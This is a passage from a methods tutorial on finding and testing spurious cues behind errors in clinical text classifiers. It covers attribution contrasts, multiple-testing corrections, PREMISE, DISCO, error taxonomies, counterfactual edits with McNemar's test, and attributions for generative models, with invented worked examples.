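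contrast = average attribution in false negatives − average attribution in true positives

Suppose a classifier misses 100 of 300 metastasis orders. Suppose also that the word "fall" has an average attribution for the metastasis protocol of −0.9 in the missed orders that contain it and −0.2 in the correctly classified orders that contain it, a contrast of −0.7. "Fall" therefore seems to lower the model's score for the protocol more in the orders it misses.

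Part of this contrast is automatic, because missed orders have lower scores and so, by completeness, their words tend to have lower attributions. The analyst should compare the contrast for "fall" with that of a typical word, not with zero.

Averages of only a few values can also vary widely by chance. If the attribution of "fall" varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.6, a contrast based on three orders per group has a standard error of 0.49, so a contrast of −0.7 could easily be due to chance. With 30 orders per group, the standard error is 0.15. A minimum of 10 or 20 occurrences per group is therefore safer than the three orders that the Stanford team required for its word lists.

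A classifier that chooses among ten protocols can confuse one with another in 90 ways, counting each pair in both directions. Analysts can start with the confusions that could do the most harm. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a visual tool for this kind of work. The user picks two classes and examines the important words in their texts.

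The analyst should also count how often each word appears, which doesn't depend on attributions at all:

| | Missed orders | Correctly classified orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Fall" present** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **"Fall" absent** | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| **Total** | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The odds that an order contains "fall" are 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 for missed orders and 20 ÷ 180 = 0.11 for correctly classified ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3 to 11. The model's recall is 33% for metastasis orders that mention a fall and 75% for those that don't.

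The words most likely to cause errors have both a high odds ratio and strong attributions. A word with a high odds ratio but attributions near zero probably marks a difficult kind of order without influencing the model itself. "Unsteady", for example, might be common in long orders for elderly patients. A word with strong attributions but an odds ratio near 1 may influence the model but causes few extra errors on this test set.

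### Why long word lists produce false alarms

If the analyst tests 17,594 words at the 5% level and none of them is related to the errors, about 880 will still look significant by chance. With that many false positives, it is easy to pick out a few that suggest a plausible explanation.

Dropping rare words before testing shortens the list and loses little. A word that appears in only two of the 300 orders can't be significant at the 5% level even if the model missed both, because that would happen by chance 11% of the time.

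The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0000028 for 17,594 words. "Fall" would pass, with a chi-squared p-value of about one in a billion, but the correction would miss many weaker but real patterns.

Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the words on the final list, is usually more practical. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this in three steps:

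1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. For the word in position k of m, calculate the limit (k ÷ m) × q, where q is the acceptable share of false alarms.
3. Find the last word whose p-value is within its limit, and keep that word and all those before it.

With q = 10% and 50 words on the final list, about five would be false alarms. The 50th word would need a p-value of at most 0.00028. The guarantee can weaken when words tend to occur together, as "lung" and "cancer" do.

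For further protection, the analyst can set aside some of the patients before looking for patterns, and later test only the shortlisted words on their orders. This works poorly if the list is long. If all 880 false alarms were retested, about 22 would reach the 5% level again, in the same direction, by chance. With a shortlist of 20 words, the analyst can apply the Bonferroni correction and test each at 0.25%. A word that passes has a repeatable association with the errors, although only an experiment can show that it causes them.

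### Searching for combinations with PREMISE

Some words are associated with errors only when they appear together. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example with questions about pictures. The word "many" appears in both correctly and wrongly answered questions, but "how" and "many" appear together only in wrongly answered ones, which suggests that the model has trouble counting.

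Their program, PREMISE, searches for such combinations using the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best set of patterns is the one that allows the shortest exact description of the data, in bits, counting the bits needed to describe the patterns themselves.

In the example above, specifying which 60 of the 300 orders contain "fall" takes 212.5 bits, the log₂ of the number of possible selections. Specifying 40 of the 100 missed orders and 20 of the 200 correctly classified ones separately takes 93.5 + 90.4 = 183.9 bits. This is 28.6 bits fewer because "fall" is more common among the missed orders. If the word were equally common in both groups, the difference would be only about 3 bits.

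PREMISE compares this saving with the number of bits needed to describe the pattern. By the paper's formula, adding a single word as a pattern takes roughly 25 bits with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 31 bits with 17,594. PREMISE would therefore keep "fall" with the smaller vocabulary and narrowly reject it with the larger one. The increase in bits acts as a built-in correction for searching through more words. PREMISE also requires a p-value below 0.01 for each candidate, but it doesn't adjust that threshold for multiple testing.

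The program starts from single words, then adds and merges patterns as long as doing so shortens the description. It can also treat related words as alternatives, so that one pattern covers "what" with "color", "colors" or "colour". In clinical notes, this could group "mets" with "metastases", which might each be too rare to stand out alone.

On artificial data with known patterns, PREMISE recovered nearly all of them, while several competing methods returned thousands of patterns where only a few existed. Hedderich and colleagues also applied PREMISE to a model that finds names of people, places and organisations. The model had an F1 of 0.93 on the kind of text it was trained on, but 0.61 on a more varied collection of texts. PREMISE summarised the errors in 190 patterns, compared with about 4,100 from a method that explains each error separately.

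Training the model further on five sentences for each of the top 50 patterns raised F1 to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for random sentences. The patterns identified useful training examples, but some reflected differences in labelling. "Wall Street", for example, had different labels in the two collections, and "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" matched Bible passages that nobody had labelled. PREMISE finds patterns in the recorded errors whether the model or the label is wrong, so experts should check the labels first.

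The program also finds patterns in correct predictions, which can point to shortcuts. In one set of questions about pictures, the answer to "Who took the photo?" was nearly always "photographer", so a model could learn to give that answer without looking at the picture.

PREMISE records which words are present but not their order, so it cannot distinguish "tumour, no bleeding" from "bleeding, no tumour". Analysts can add other information as if it were a word. Hedderich and colleagues added the correct answers, and a hospital could add the ward, the age group or the type of form. At Stanford, adding age groups could have shown whether errors were really more common at certain ages. The experiments did not include clinical text, but a hospital can try the method with PyPremise, a Python library described in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*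 (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023).

### Searching for phrases with DISCO

DISCO, a method by Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), looks for phrases that push a model towards one class. It searches the training texts and the model's predictions, so it doesn't need any errors and may therefore find shortcuts that work on the test data.

The program first collects frequent phrases and measures how strongly each goes with a predicted class:

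NPMI = ln[P(class given phrase) ÷ P(class)] ÷ −ln P(phrase and class)

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 0 if a phrase and a class are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose "rule out" appears in 100 of 1,000 orders. The model assigns 370 of the 1,000 orders to the tumour protocol, including 90 of the 100 that contain "rule out". NPMI is then ln(0.90 ÷ 0.37) ÷ −ln(0.09) = 0.37.

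DISCO then inserts each remaining phrase into texts for which the model had no clear preference. If the average score for the class exceeds 0.7, it reports the phrase as a rule. With BERT and a set of film reviews, this process reduced 350 frequent phrases to 154 rules. One rule was that "because he's" leads to a negative prediction, though the phrase expresses no opinion. A word-by-word analysis could miss this, since "because" and "he's" may have little effect separately.

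Zhang and colleagues call these rules causal, but inserting the phrases often makes the text ungrammatical, a weakness shared by LIME and erasure tests. To test whether DISCO finds known shortcuts, they planted phrases in the training data. DISCO found the phrases in three of four datasets when 80% of the training texts contained them and 90% of those texts had the same label. A form heading may be almost that common in clinical data, but wording used only at one small clinic would be much rarer.

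DISCO also doesn't distinguish spurious cues from legitimate ones. Four machine learning developers judged whether each rule was a bad reason for a prediction. Their agreement (multi-rater kappa) ranged from −0.04 to 1 depending on the model and dataset. Clinicians would have to judge the rules for clinical text, and they might disagree just as much about short phrases.

### Sorting errors by hand

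Some errors have the same cause but no words in common. For example, misclassified notes about a relative's illness might mention a mother, a brother or "her son", and a person will recognise the similarity more easily than a word search would.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Advancing Systematic Error Analysis*, developed categories for this kind of sorting. They began with 17 error classes from published studies. They then ran two programs from the Mayo Clinic, one for signs of delirium and one for falls, on records from two other health systems. The fall detector, a BERT model, had an F1 of 0.97 at the Mayo Clinic, but 0.21 and 0.82 at the other two systems.

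Two specialists sorted the resulting 2,804 errors, and teams at three universities tried the categories on their own models. The final taxonomy has 43 classes. *Error Prompt Guideline*, a coding guide for a later project with the same categories, gives examples:

| Class | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The model overlooks a denial | "No history of confusion" |
| Section | It ignores the heading above the text | "Diabetes: Yes" under "Family History" |
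| Temporal status | It treats a past condition as current | Hallucinations that have resolved |
| Subject | It attributes another person's condition to the patient | A grandfather's hypertension |
| Exclusion | It counts a mention that does not describe the patient's condition | "Fall prevention education" |
| Homonym | It confuses two meanings of a word | "Fall asleep" |
| Implied inference | It misses an event described indirectly | "Landing flat on his back" |

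The most common class was "missing annotation", at 58% of the errors, so most of the apparent model errors seem to have been label errors. Negation accounted for 22% of all errors, or about half of the errors other than missing annotations.

These percentages mainly describe false positives, which made up 92% of the errors. False negatives had different causes, mostly indirect descriptions, synonyms and variations in spelling or word form. A team that analyzed both kinds together would hardly notice the causes of the false negatives, so it should report the two kinds separately.

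Fu and colleagues designed the taxonomy for programs that find medical concepts in notes. A team working on imaging orders would need to add classes, for example one for orders with several plausible protocols. The team would also need to divide broad classes like "negation" into specific patterns, such as "a list of symptoms with one negation at the end", to predict which texts a model will get wrong.

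### Using language models to sort errors

Sorting thousands of errors by hand takes months, so Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested in *MedError* whether language models could help. They compared six models' classifications of 1,187 errors from three hospitals with those made by experts. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 of 0.51 with 26 classes and 0.64 with 15. The smallest, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.12 and 0.21, respectively.

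For comparison, the two specialists in the earlier project agreed with each other at F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.75 in two practice rounds. Those figures come from different errors, so they are only a rough guide to what a model could achieve. Newer models may do better than the six in this test.

The models were less accurate on errors from BERT-like networks than on errors from programs with handwritten rules. Liu and colleagues expected this, because errors from written rules are easier to trace. The project's *Prompt template* supplies the sentence, the program's output and whether the error is a false positive or false negative. A language model with only this information can describe what is difficult about a sentence, but it has to guess why the classifier failed.

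Liu and colleagues recommend that people review the results. The language model could suggest a class for every error, while experts code a random sample without seeing the suggestions. If its suggestions closely match the experts' codes on the sample, the team can use them to decide which other errors to read, but the counts in the final report should come from the experts.

### How little five errors can show

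*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk of generalising from a few cases. The study used DeBERTa, a language model related to BERT, to sort abstracts of medical papers into five categories without training it on the task. The model correctly identified 75% to 86% of the abstracts in each of four specific categories, such as cancer and heart disease, but only 6% of those in the fifth, "general pathological conditions".

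That left about 940 errors among 1,000 general abstracts. The team examined five of them with SHAP and named three "systemic failure mechanisms":

| Named mechanism | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical hypersensitivity | 2 | "Biopsy" leads to the cancer category |
| Semantic overlap | 2 | "Pressure" and "blood" lead to the cardiovascular category |
| Loss of attribution coherence | 1 | "It" and "diagnose" have the highest attributions |

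Even if the five abstracts were a random sample, two cases out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 5% to 85%, and one case with 0.5% to 72%. A mechanism behind a fifth of all errors would have a 33% chance of not appearing in the sample.

One of the five misclassified abstracts may not be a model error. It describes cells turning cancerous after a viral infection, and the model assigned it to the cancer category. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues list it as misclassified, but also write that the model identified the correct label. Without it, the only evidence for "lexical hypersensitivity" is one abstract about lung biopsies.

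The team acknowledges that larger samples are needed to measure how common each mechanism is, but calls the five cases representative. The cases are useful as a source of hypotheses, such as the suspicion about "biopsy". The team could have checked that one with the predictions it already had, by counting how often the model chose cancer for general abstracts with and without the word. Most of the 940 errors are more likely explained by the general category itself, since its abstracts share much of their vocabulary with the other four categories.

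### Coding errors without seeing the highlights

Highlighted words encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for an explanation one already has in mind. A reviewer who sees "biopsy" highlighted will probably conclude that the word caused the error and stop looking for other causes. After a few similar cases, the reviewer starts to expect the pattern and may read ambiguous cases as further examples of it.

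Blind coding reduces the risk that knowing which texts the model misclassified will influence the coders, as it does when experts reread labels. Coders read a mixture of misclassified texts and correctly classified texts with the same labels, without seeing predictions or highlights. They mark features such as a negation, a past illness or a mention of a relative. The team reveals which texts the model misclassified only after the coding is finished. If coders marked a past illness in 30 of 60 misclassified texts and 12 of 60 correctly classified ones, the odds ratio is (30 ÷ 30) ÷ (12 ÷ 48) = 4.

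The attributions come last, as separate evidence. The team can test the reviewers by highlighting random words in some of the texts. If reviewers find the random highlights as convincing as the real attributions, the team can learn little about the model from their judgements.

A second, independent coder can test whether the categories are clear enough for others to use. Fu and colleagues' specialists disagreed most about "exclusion", followed by "missing annotation" and "implied inference". They resolved their differences in meetings and clarified the definitions. Some errors fit more than one category, so coders should be able to choose several. A second coder does not replace blinding, because two people who see the same highlights can agree on a wrong explanation.

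### Writing up a finding

A usable finding states the trigger, the wrong output, the frequency and some examples. The trigger has to be specific enough for someone else to pick out the affected texts. For the metastasis orders, the entry might look like this, with invented results for the second data set:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The order mentions a fall, and the patient needs the metastasis protocol |
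| Wrong output | Head injury protocol |
| Frequency | The model missed 40 of 60 orders with the trigger and 60 of 240 without it |
| Second data set | It missed 17 of 28 with the trigger and 31 of 122 without it |
| Examples | Five missed orders chosen at random, and five with the trigger that the model classified correctly |
| Evidence so far | "Fall" has strongly negative attributions for the metastasis protocol in the missed orders; nobody has yet changed the word to see whether the prediction changes |

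The failure rate for a trigger should cover all orders that contain it, including those the model classified correctly. Knowing that 40 of the 100 missed orders mention a fall doesn't show whether the model fails on most orders that mention a fall or only a few. The correctly classified orders may also show that the trigger is too broad. If the model handles "fall last year" well and fails only on "fall yesterday", the trigger should be narrowed to a recent fall.

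## Testing whether a suspected cue causes the errors

In the invented metastasis orders, the model missed two-thirds of those that mention a fall and a quarter of the rest. The word may have caused the extra errors, or it may only mark patients whose orders are hard to classify. People who fall are often old and have several illnesses, and orders with several clinical questions are difficult with or without the word. Suppose an analyst divides the same 300 orders by the number of illnesses they mention:

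| Illnesses in the order | Missed, fall mentioned | Missed, no fall mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Several | 39 of 52 (75%) | 44 of 58 (76%) |
| One | 1 of 8 (13%) | 16 of 182 (9%) |
| **All orders** | **40 of 60 (67%)** | **60 of 240 (25%)** |

Within each row, the word "fall" barely changes the error rate. The model makes more errors on complex orders, and most orders that mention a fall are complex. Training it to ignore the word would help very few patients.

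A neutral word can also influence a model directly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a relative of BERT on shop reviews filtered so that "movie" appeared only in negative ones. Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in the model's internal representation included "film" and "music"; afterwards, they included "disappointing" and "flawed". The most direct way to test whether a suspected word influences the model is to change only that word and run the model again.

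### Designing the edit

An analyst can insert, delete or replace a cue:

- **Insertion** tests whether the cue can produce the error. The analyst adds "one fall last year" to metastasis orders that don't mention a fall and counts how many the model now gets wrong.
- **Deletion** tests whether existing errors depend on the cue. The analyst removes the fall from missed orders and counts how many the model now gets right.
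- **Replacement** can separate a word from its meaning. In the experiment by Chew and colleagues, "movie" became a negative word but "film" hardly changed, so replacing one with the other would remove the cue and keep the sense.

The edit must not change the correct label. For a patient with lung cancer and new headaches, the metastasis protocol is still correct if the edited text mentions "one fall last year", but it might not be if the text says "fell this morning and hit his head". A clinician should therefore read the original and edited texts without seeing the model's predictions and decide whether the same class is correct for both. Automatic checks are less reliable. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had one language model write edits and another check them. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their label. For the other six, a changed prediction might have been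 correct.

The analyst also needs a neutral edit that changes about as much of the text, because models can change their answers after almost any edit. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased the questions, changing a similar share of the words, the answer changed in 14.1%, so the gender-swap result alone would have looked like evidence of bias.

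They then re-examined a benchmark study that had reported clinical models to be sensitive to gender and writing style. With paraphrases as the comparison, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% level. The method can still detect some real effects, since it found a clear gender bias in a model that predicted people's occupations from their biographies.

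These results make the gender swaps by Sakib and colleagues harder to interpret. They changed the patient's gender in the prompt but not in the note, so the prompt could have "man" where the note still had "she". Their table doesn't show how often answers changed after a neutral edit to the prompt, and some of the changed answers may reflect general instability.

One of their checks suggests that borderline cases are not the whole explanation. If they were, a small push towards the correct answer should have fixed a larger share of the gender-dependent errors than of the others. It fixed 13.7% of the gender-dependent errors and 14.8% of the others.

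### Counting the changed predictions

Suppose a team inserts a cue into 200 notes, none of which belong to the class that the cue suggests. The model's predictions change as follows:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before the edit** | 152 | 18 | 170 |
| **Wrong before the edit** | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| **Total** | 156 | 44 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the notes on which the model went from right to wrong (b) or from wrong to right (c):

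McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (18 − 4)² ÷ 22 = 8.9

If the edit had no systematic effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 8.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. With so few changed predictions, calculating the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 is safer, and that probability is 0.004. If five or fewer predictions change, the result cannot reach the 5% level even if they all change in the same direction, so the team would need more notes.

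Accuracy fell from 85% to 78%, a drop of 7 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 11.5. The team should report this drop because the p-value does not show how large the effect is. They should also report how many predictions changed in each direction. If 11 had changed each way, the statistic would be zero, although the edit would have changed the result for 22 patients.

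The example still needs a control, such as a neutral insertion of the same length. Suppose the model is right on 168 of the 200 notes with the neutral phrase and 156 with the cue. The team can compare the two edited versions directly with McNemar's test. If the model is right only with the neutral phrase on 17 notes and only with the cue on 5, the statistic is (17 − 5)² ÷ 22 = 6.5, with a p-value of about 0.01. The effect specific to the cue is 6 percentage points, with an interval of about 1.5 to 10.5. Testing each edit against the original and finding that only one has a significant effect would not be enough, because the difference between the two effects could still be due to chance.

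The choice of notes can also distort the result:

- If the team edits only misclassified notes, predictions can change from wrong to right but never from right to wrong. Any disturbance will then seem to help, and only the comparison with a neutral edit is informative.
- If the notes include the class that the cue suggests, the cue will correct some errors in that class while causing others elsewhere, and the two effects can cancel out.
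- If several notes come from the same patient, they are not independent, and McNemar's test will make the result look more certain than it is. The team can use one note per patient.

Counts of changed predictions miss smaller effects. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a score falls from 0.95 to 0.85 but the prediction stays the same. They found that measures based on each text's scores detected effects much more reliably than the share of changed predictions. For each note, an analyst can take the suspected class's score with the cue, subtract its score with the neutral edit, and test whether the average difference is above zero. If the average is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.20 over 200 notes, the standard error is 0.014 and the effect is clear, even if few predictions change. Keeping the sign of each difference shows whether the cue pushes the model towards the suspected class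 or only makes it less stable.

### Strong associations that models do not use

UNMASK automates most of this process. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then removes each pattern from a sample of texts and measures the average change in the tested model's score for the associated label. A pattern passes if removing it lowers that score significantly and by more than three percentage points.

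A cue's odds ratio in the training data cannot show whether a particular model uses that cue. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT depended on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. Neither model depended on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though its odds ratio for contradiction was 10.

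The program also found words with average odds ratios of about 5 in two sets of film reviews. It could test 13 of these words, and the model depended on none of them. The edits had to preserve each review's opinion, so they presumably expressed it in other words, and the model still recognised it. A model that judges reviews must respond to words of praise and complaint, but this result suggests that no single word was essential.

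The experiments did not include clinical text. The edits also sometimes removed several patterns at once, in which case the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. In a test on toxic online comments, BERT seemed to depend on all ten patterns when the program removed them together, but on only nine when the program removed them one at a time.

### A cue in chest X-ray reports

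BEE, a method described by Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, has produced a clinical example. It trains a simple classifier on a language model's numerical representations of texts. Because phrases have the same kind of representation, BEE can rank neutral phrases by how closely they match what the classifier learned for each class. Like DISCO, it doesn't need any misclassifications.

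The team applied BEE to MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-ray reports labelled "finding" or "no finding". BEE identified "chest examination" as a cue for "no finding". Abnormal reports name the disease, while normal ones often say that the examination showed no problems. The team then added "chest examination" to every report. This did not change any report's correct label, but recall for "no finding" rose by 2.1% and recall for "finding" fell by 2.2%. If these are percentage points, adding the phrase would make the model miss about 22 more of every 1,000 abnormal reports.

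The opposite changes suggest a shift towards "no finding", because random disturbance would tend to lower both figures. Averaging the two classes would have hidden almost all of the shift. However, any added phrase that names no disease might make a report look more normal. The team would need to repeat the test with a neutral phrase such as "hospital department" to find out how much of the effect comes from "chest examination" itself.

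The classifier also assigned "no finding" to a sentence stating that the chest examination "found signs of disease". Păduraru and colleagues wrote that sentence to exploit the cue, using both "chest examination" and a similar phrase, "chest radiograph". The result shows that the error is possible, but not how often it occurs in real reports.

### Cues that are partly clinical

Some cues should affect the prediction. Age is a risk factor for many diseases, and the ward can indicate how ill a patient is. Even a doctor's name can be informative if that doctor sees only severe cases. Changing such a cue may change the correct answer, so the analyst can't simply count right and wrong predictions.

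van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2022), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, dealt with this by measuring how scores changed and leaving the judgement to clinicians. They took 9,829 hospital admission notes and created versions with different ages, genders and ethnicities. They then compared average predictions from three BERT models of the risk of death and of common diagnoses. The models had similar AUROCs, between 0.83 and 0.84 for both tasks after rounding. (AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.)

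Age affected the models' predictions very differently. CORe, a model with extra pretraining on patient outcomes, predicted a much higher risk of death for older patients. BioBERT's prediction hardly changed with age until the note described the patient as over 90. A clinician would expect the risk to rise steadily, so in this case BioBERT's lack of response to age is the warning sign. All three models also gave patients aged 73 a higher risk of irregular heartbeat than patients aged 74, a difference that has no medical explanation.

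Mentioning any of four ethnicities lowered the predicted risk of death in all three models. PubMedBERT's average prediction, for example, fell from 0.333 to between 0.329 and 0.331. The extra words alone might explain this drop. Comparing ethnicities with each other is more informative because each version of the note contains a similar insertion. In these comparisons, CORe and BioBERT gave lower scores for many diagnoses when the note described the patient as African American, which could lead doctors to order fewer tests.

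Before running such a test, clinicians should write down the direction and rough size of the change they expect, because afterwards they could easily find a medical reason for almost any result. The analyst can also choose edits that change the cue but keep most of its clinical meaning, such as swapping the names of two wards with similar patients or the signatures of two colleagues who share the same patients.

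### Comparing sensitivity with clinicians' judgement

Another approach is to rank many words by how sensitive a model is to them, then compare that ranking with clinicians'. *Language Model Classifier Aligns Better with Physician Word Sensitivity than XGBoost* (Cao, Yang et al., 2022) did this with two models that use discharge notes to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The models were BioClinicalBERT, which was pretrained on clinical notes, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and here used only weighted word counts.

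For each of 49 words, the team replaced its first occurrence in every note that contained it and measured the average absolute change in the predicted probability. They used 15 replacements per word: five random words, five common ones and five that fitted the context. In an earlier version they replaced every occurrence, but this made frequent words look more important simply because the edit changed more of the text.

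Three clinicians scored the same 49 words by importance. The rank correlation with their scores was 0.58 for BioClinicalBERT and 0.13 for XGBoost, although XGBoost had a slightly higher AUROC (0.715 against 0.700). For example, XGBoost ranked "increase" fourth, while BioClinicalBERT ranked it 48th and the clinicians also placed it low. On notes from a second hospital system, XGBoost's AUROC fell to 0.605 and BioClinicalBERT's to 0.633.

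Cao and colleagues take the larger drop as partial support for their measure. The support is weak because there are only two models, and they differ in many other ways. The notes also differed between hospitals, since the training notes came from intensive care patients and the new ones from all departments.

A word that clinicians rank low is not necessarily a spurious cue either. XGBoost was most sensitive to "expired", which the clinicians ranked around 16th. In discharge notes, the word usually means that the patient died and so cannot be readmitted. If such notes remained in the data, the word predicted the label very well but was useless for deciding which living patients need follow-up.

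The replacements also often changed the note's meaning. Replacing "stroke" with "flu" should change a prediction, so high sensitivity to a disease name is usually desirable. The ranking can suggest suspected cues, such as "increase", which the team would then have to test with edits that preserve the label.

### Reading context or matching keywords

The same distinction between suspicion and proof applies to Jiang, Wang and colleagues' *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* (2026). They trained models to find Chinese progress notes that mention a reason to protect a patient's stomach with acid-reducing drugs. The best model, CatBoost, is another program based on decision trees and had an F1 of 0.727. The test set contained 571 notes from only ten patients.

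Two pharmacists read every false positive and false negative to find out whether the model had used the context or only matched keywords. One false positive, a note describing a suspected small bleed around the brain, scored 0.990. The team attributes this to the word "bleeding", which the model probably associated with a history of stomach bleeding. One false negative, which scored 0.040, recorded an operation from 1 pm to 6 pm. Operations longer than three hours count as a reason for treatment, but the note gave only the start and end times.

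Keyword matching is a plausible explanation, partly because CatBoost received only weighted counts of words and word pairs, so it could not have subtracted one time from another. But the team didn't edit either note to test this, and the label of the first is debatable. Their guideline lists strokes and similar events in the brain among the reasons for treatment, and bleeding around the brain can be such an event, so the model's answer may have been correct even if it came from keyword matching.

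Simple edits could test both explanations. For the first note, the team could replace "bleeding" with another description of the same scan and see whether the score falls. For the second, they could add "the operation lasted five hours". If the score rises, the model responds to a long duration when it is stated but cannot calculate it from the times. They could also change the end time to 2 pm, which would make the correct label negative. A model that could calculate the duration would give the two versions very different scores. Edits that change the correct label usefully complement those that preserve it, because a model that ignored the text would pass every test that requires a stable prediction.

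### Templates, writing style and unnatural text

Some cues are spread across a whole document. If a model recognises a form by any of five headings, deleting one heading will change nothing, because the other four remain. The analyst should delete all five together and, as a control, delete neutral text of the same length elsewhere. If deleting all the headings from the Swedish side-effect reports narrows the gap in recall, the analyst can restore them one at a time to see which ones matter.

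Writing style is harder to isolate, since it consists of many small choices. UNMASK cannot find such cues, because its patterns must be short pieces of code. A language model can rewrite each report twice, once in a consumer's style and once in a health worker's. Comparing the two versions with each other is better than comparing either with the original, because rewriting may leave traces in both. A clinician should check that the medical facts are the same in both. The rewrites may still differ in length or detail, so the result applies to the style as a whole.

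Edits can also produce unnatural text, as happens when erasure tests delete single words. Removing a complete clause and repairing the sentence is safer. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) describes a test that removes one symptom at a time while keeping the grammar and punctuation intact. This measures how much the model's diagnosis depends on each symptom, but it doesn't test for spurious cues, because removing a symptom removes real evidence and may change the correct answer.

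An analyst can also test several wordings of the same edit, such as "one fall last year", "fell once in 2024" and "previous fall", by inserting each into a separate copy of each order. If all three make the model more likely to choose the head injury protocol, the idea of a fall probably matters. If only one does, the cause may be a particular word or an awkward sentence.

### When nobody can edit the text

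Sometimes the analyst cannot edit the texts, for example because a vendor's system accepts only notes stored in the patient record. The analyst then has to compare existing texts with and without the cue.

Ravuru and Srivastava use such a comparison to screen patterns before editing. They select texts that contain the cue but belong to a different class from the one it suggests, and check how often the model still predicts the suggested class. Suppose that, among orders that need another protocol, the model assigns the head injury protocol to 45 of the 300 that mention a fall (15%) and 81 of the 2,700 that don't (3%). The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 16.

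That difference could still come from other features of the orders. The analyst should repeat the comparison among patients from the same ward who are similar in age and number of illnesses. If the difference disappears, as in the table at the start of this section, the cue was probably only a marker. If it remains, the cue is more likely to be the cause, but the groups may still differ in ways nobody recorded.

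A second site can help if the cue appears in the notes of different kinds of patients there. At a geriatric clinic that records every past fall, for example, the patients whose notes mention a fall are not just the most complex ones. If the model still assigns the head injury protocol too often when the word "fall" appears, the word itself is more likely to be the cause. If the model makes this error equally often with and without the word, complexity is the better explanation.

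If one ward in a hospital drops a suspected heading from its form on a known date, the analyst can compare the model's error rate before and after the change, using a ward that kept the old form as a control. A fall in errors only on the first ward would suggest that the heading was causing errors, provided that the ward's patients and staff did not change at the same time.

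## When the classifier is a generative model

A hospital that prompts a large generative model instead of training a classifier receives its answers as text. The model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so the same clinical order can get different answers on different runs. The prompt is part of the input, and its wording, its examples or the arrangement of its protocol list can also cause errors. If the hospital uses the model through a vendor's interface, it may receive only text, without gradients or even scores.

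A finding may therefore hold for only one prompt and one version of the model. Analysts should record both, along with the settings, and repeat the tests when any of them changes.

A generative model may also misclassify an order because the jargon in it was rare in the model's pretraining text. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How Does My Language Model Understand Clinical Text?*, found that open models understood clinical jargon better the more often it appeared in their pretraining text, and that jargon common in clinical notes was often rare there. When a prompted model misclassifies an order, it makes sense to check for unusual abbreviations first.

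### Attributions for a generated answer

If the model's weights are open, the analyst can still compute attributions, but first has to choose which number to explain. This is easiest if the prompt gives each protocol a letter and asks for the letter alone. The target can then be

F = ln P(letter of the wrong protocol) − ln P(letter of the right protocol)

F equals the difference between the two logits, as with an ordinary classifier. Suppose the model gives the head injury protocol a probability of 0.60 and the metastasis protocol 0.30, so F is 0.69. Deleting the mention of a fall changes the probabilities to 0.20 and 0.72, which lowers F by 1.97 to −1.28 and reverses the choice. The analyst should also check how much probability goes to tokens that are not letters. If the most likely first token is "Based", the model is about to write a sentence, and the letters' probabilities are a poor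 guide to its eventual answer.

For longer answers, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of the whole sequence:

ln P(answer given text) = sum over all answer tokens of ln P(token given text and earlier answer tokens)

Each token adds a zero or negative term to a protocol name's score, so long names tend to score lower than short ones. Labeling the protocols with single letters instead avoids this problem.

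A model that reasons in writing before it answers is harder to explain, because its last sentence of reasoning may almost determine the answer. Attributions for the answer will then highlight that sentence rather than the order. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that integrated gradients can produce different word maps for the same model, prompt and output, depending on what the analyst wants to explain. In its example, an explanation of what "noir" means in the output should point to "black" in the input, not to the words the model has just generated. For a misclassified order, the analyst could explain the reasoning sentence that first mentions the wrong protocol instead of the answer.

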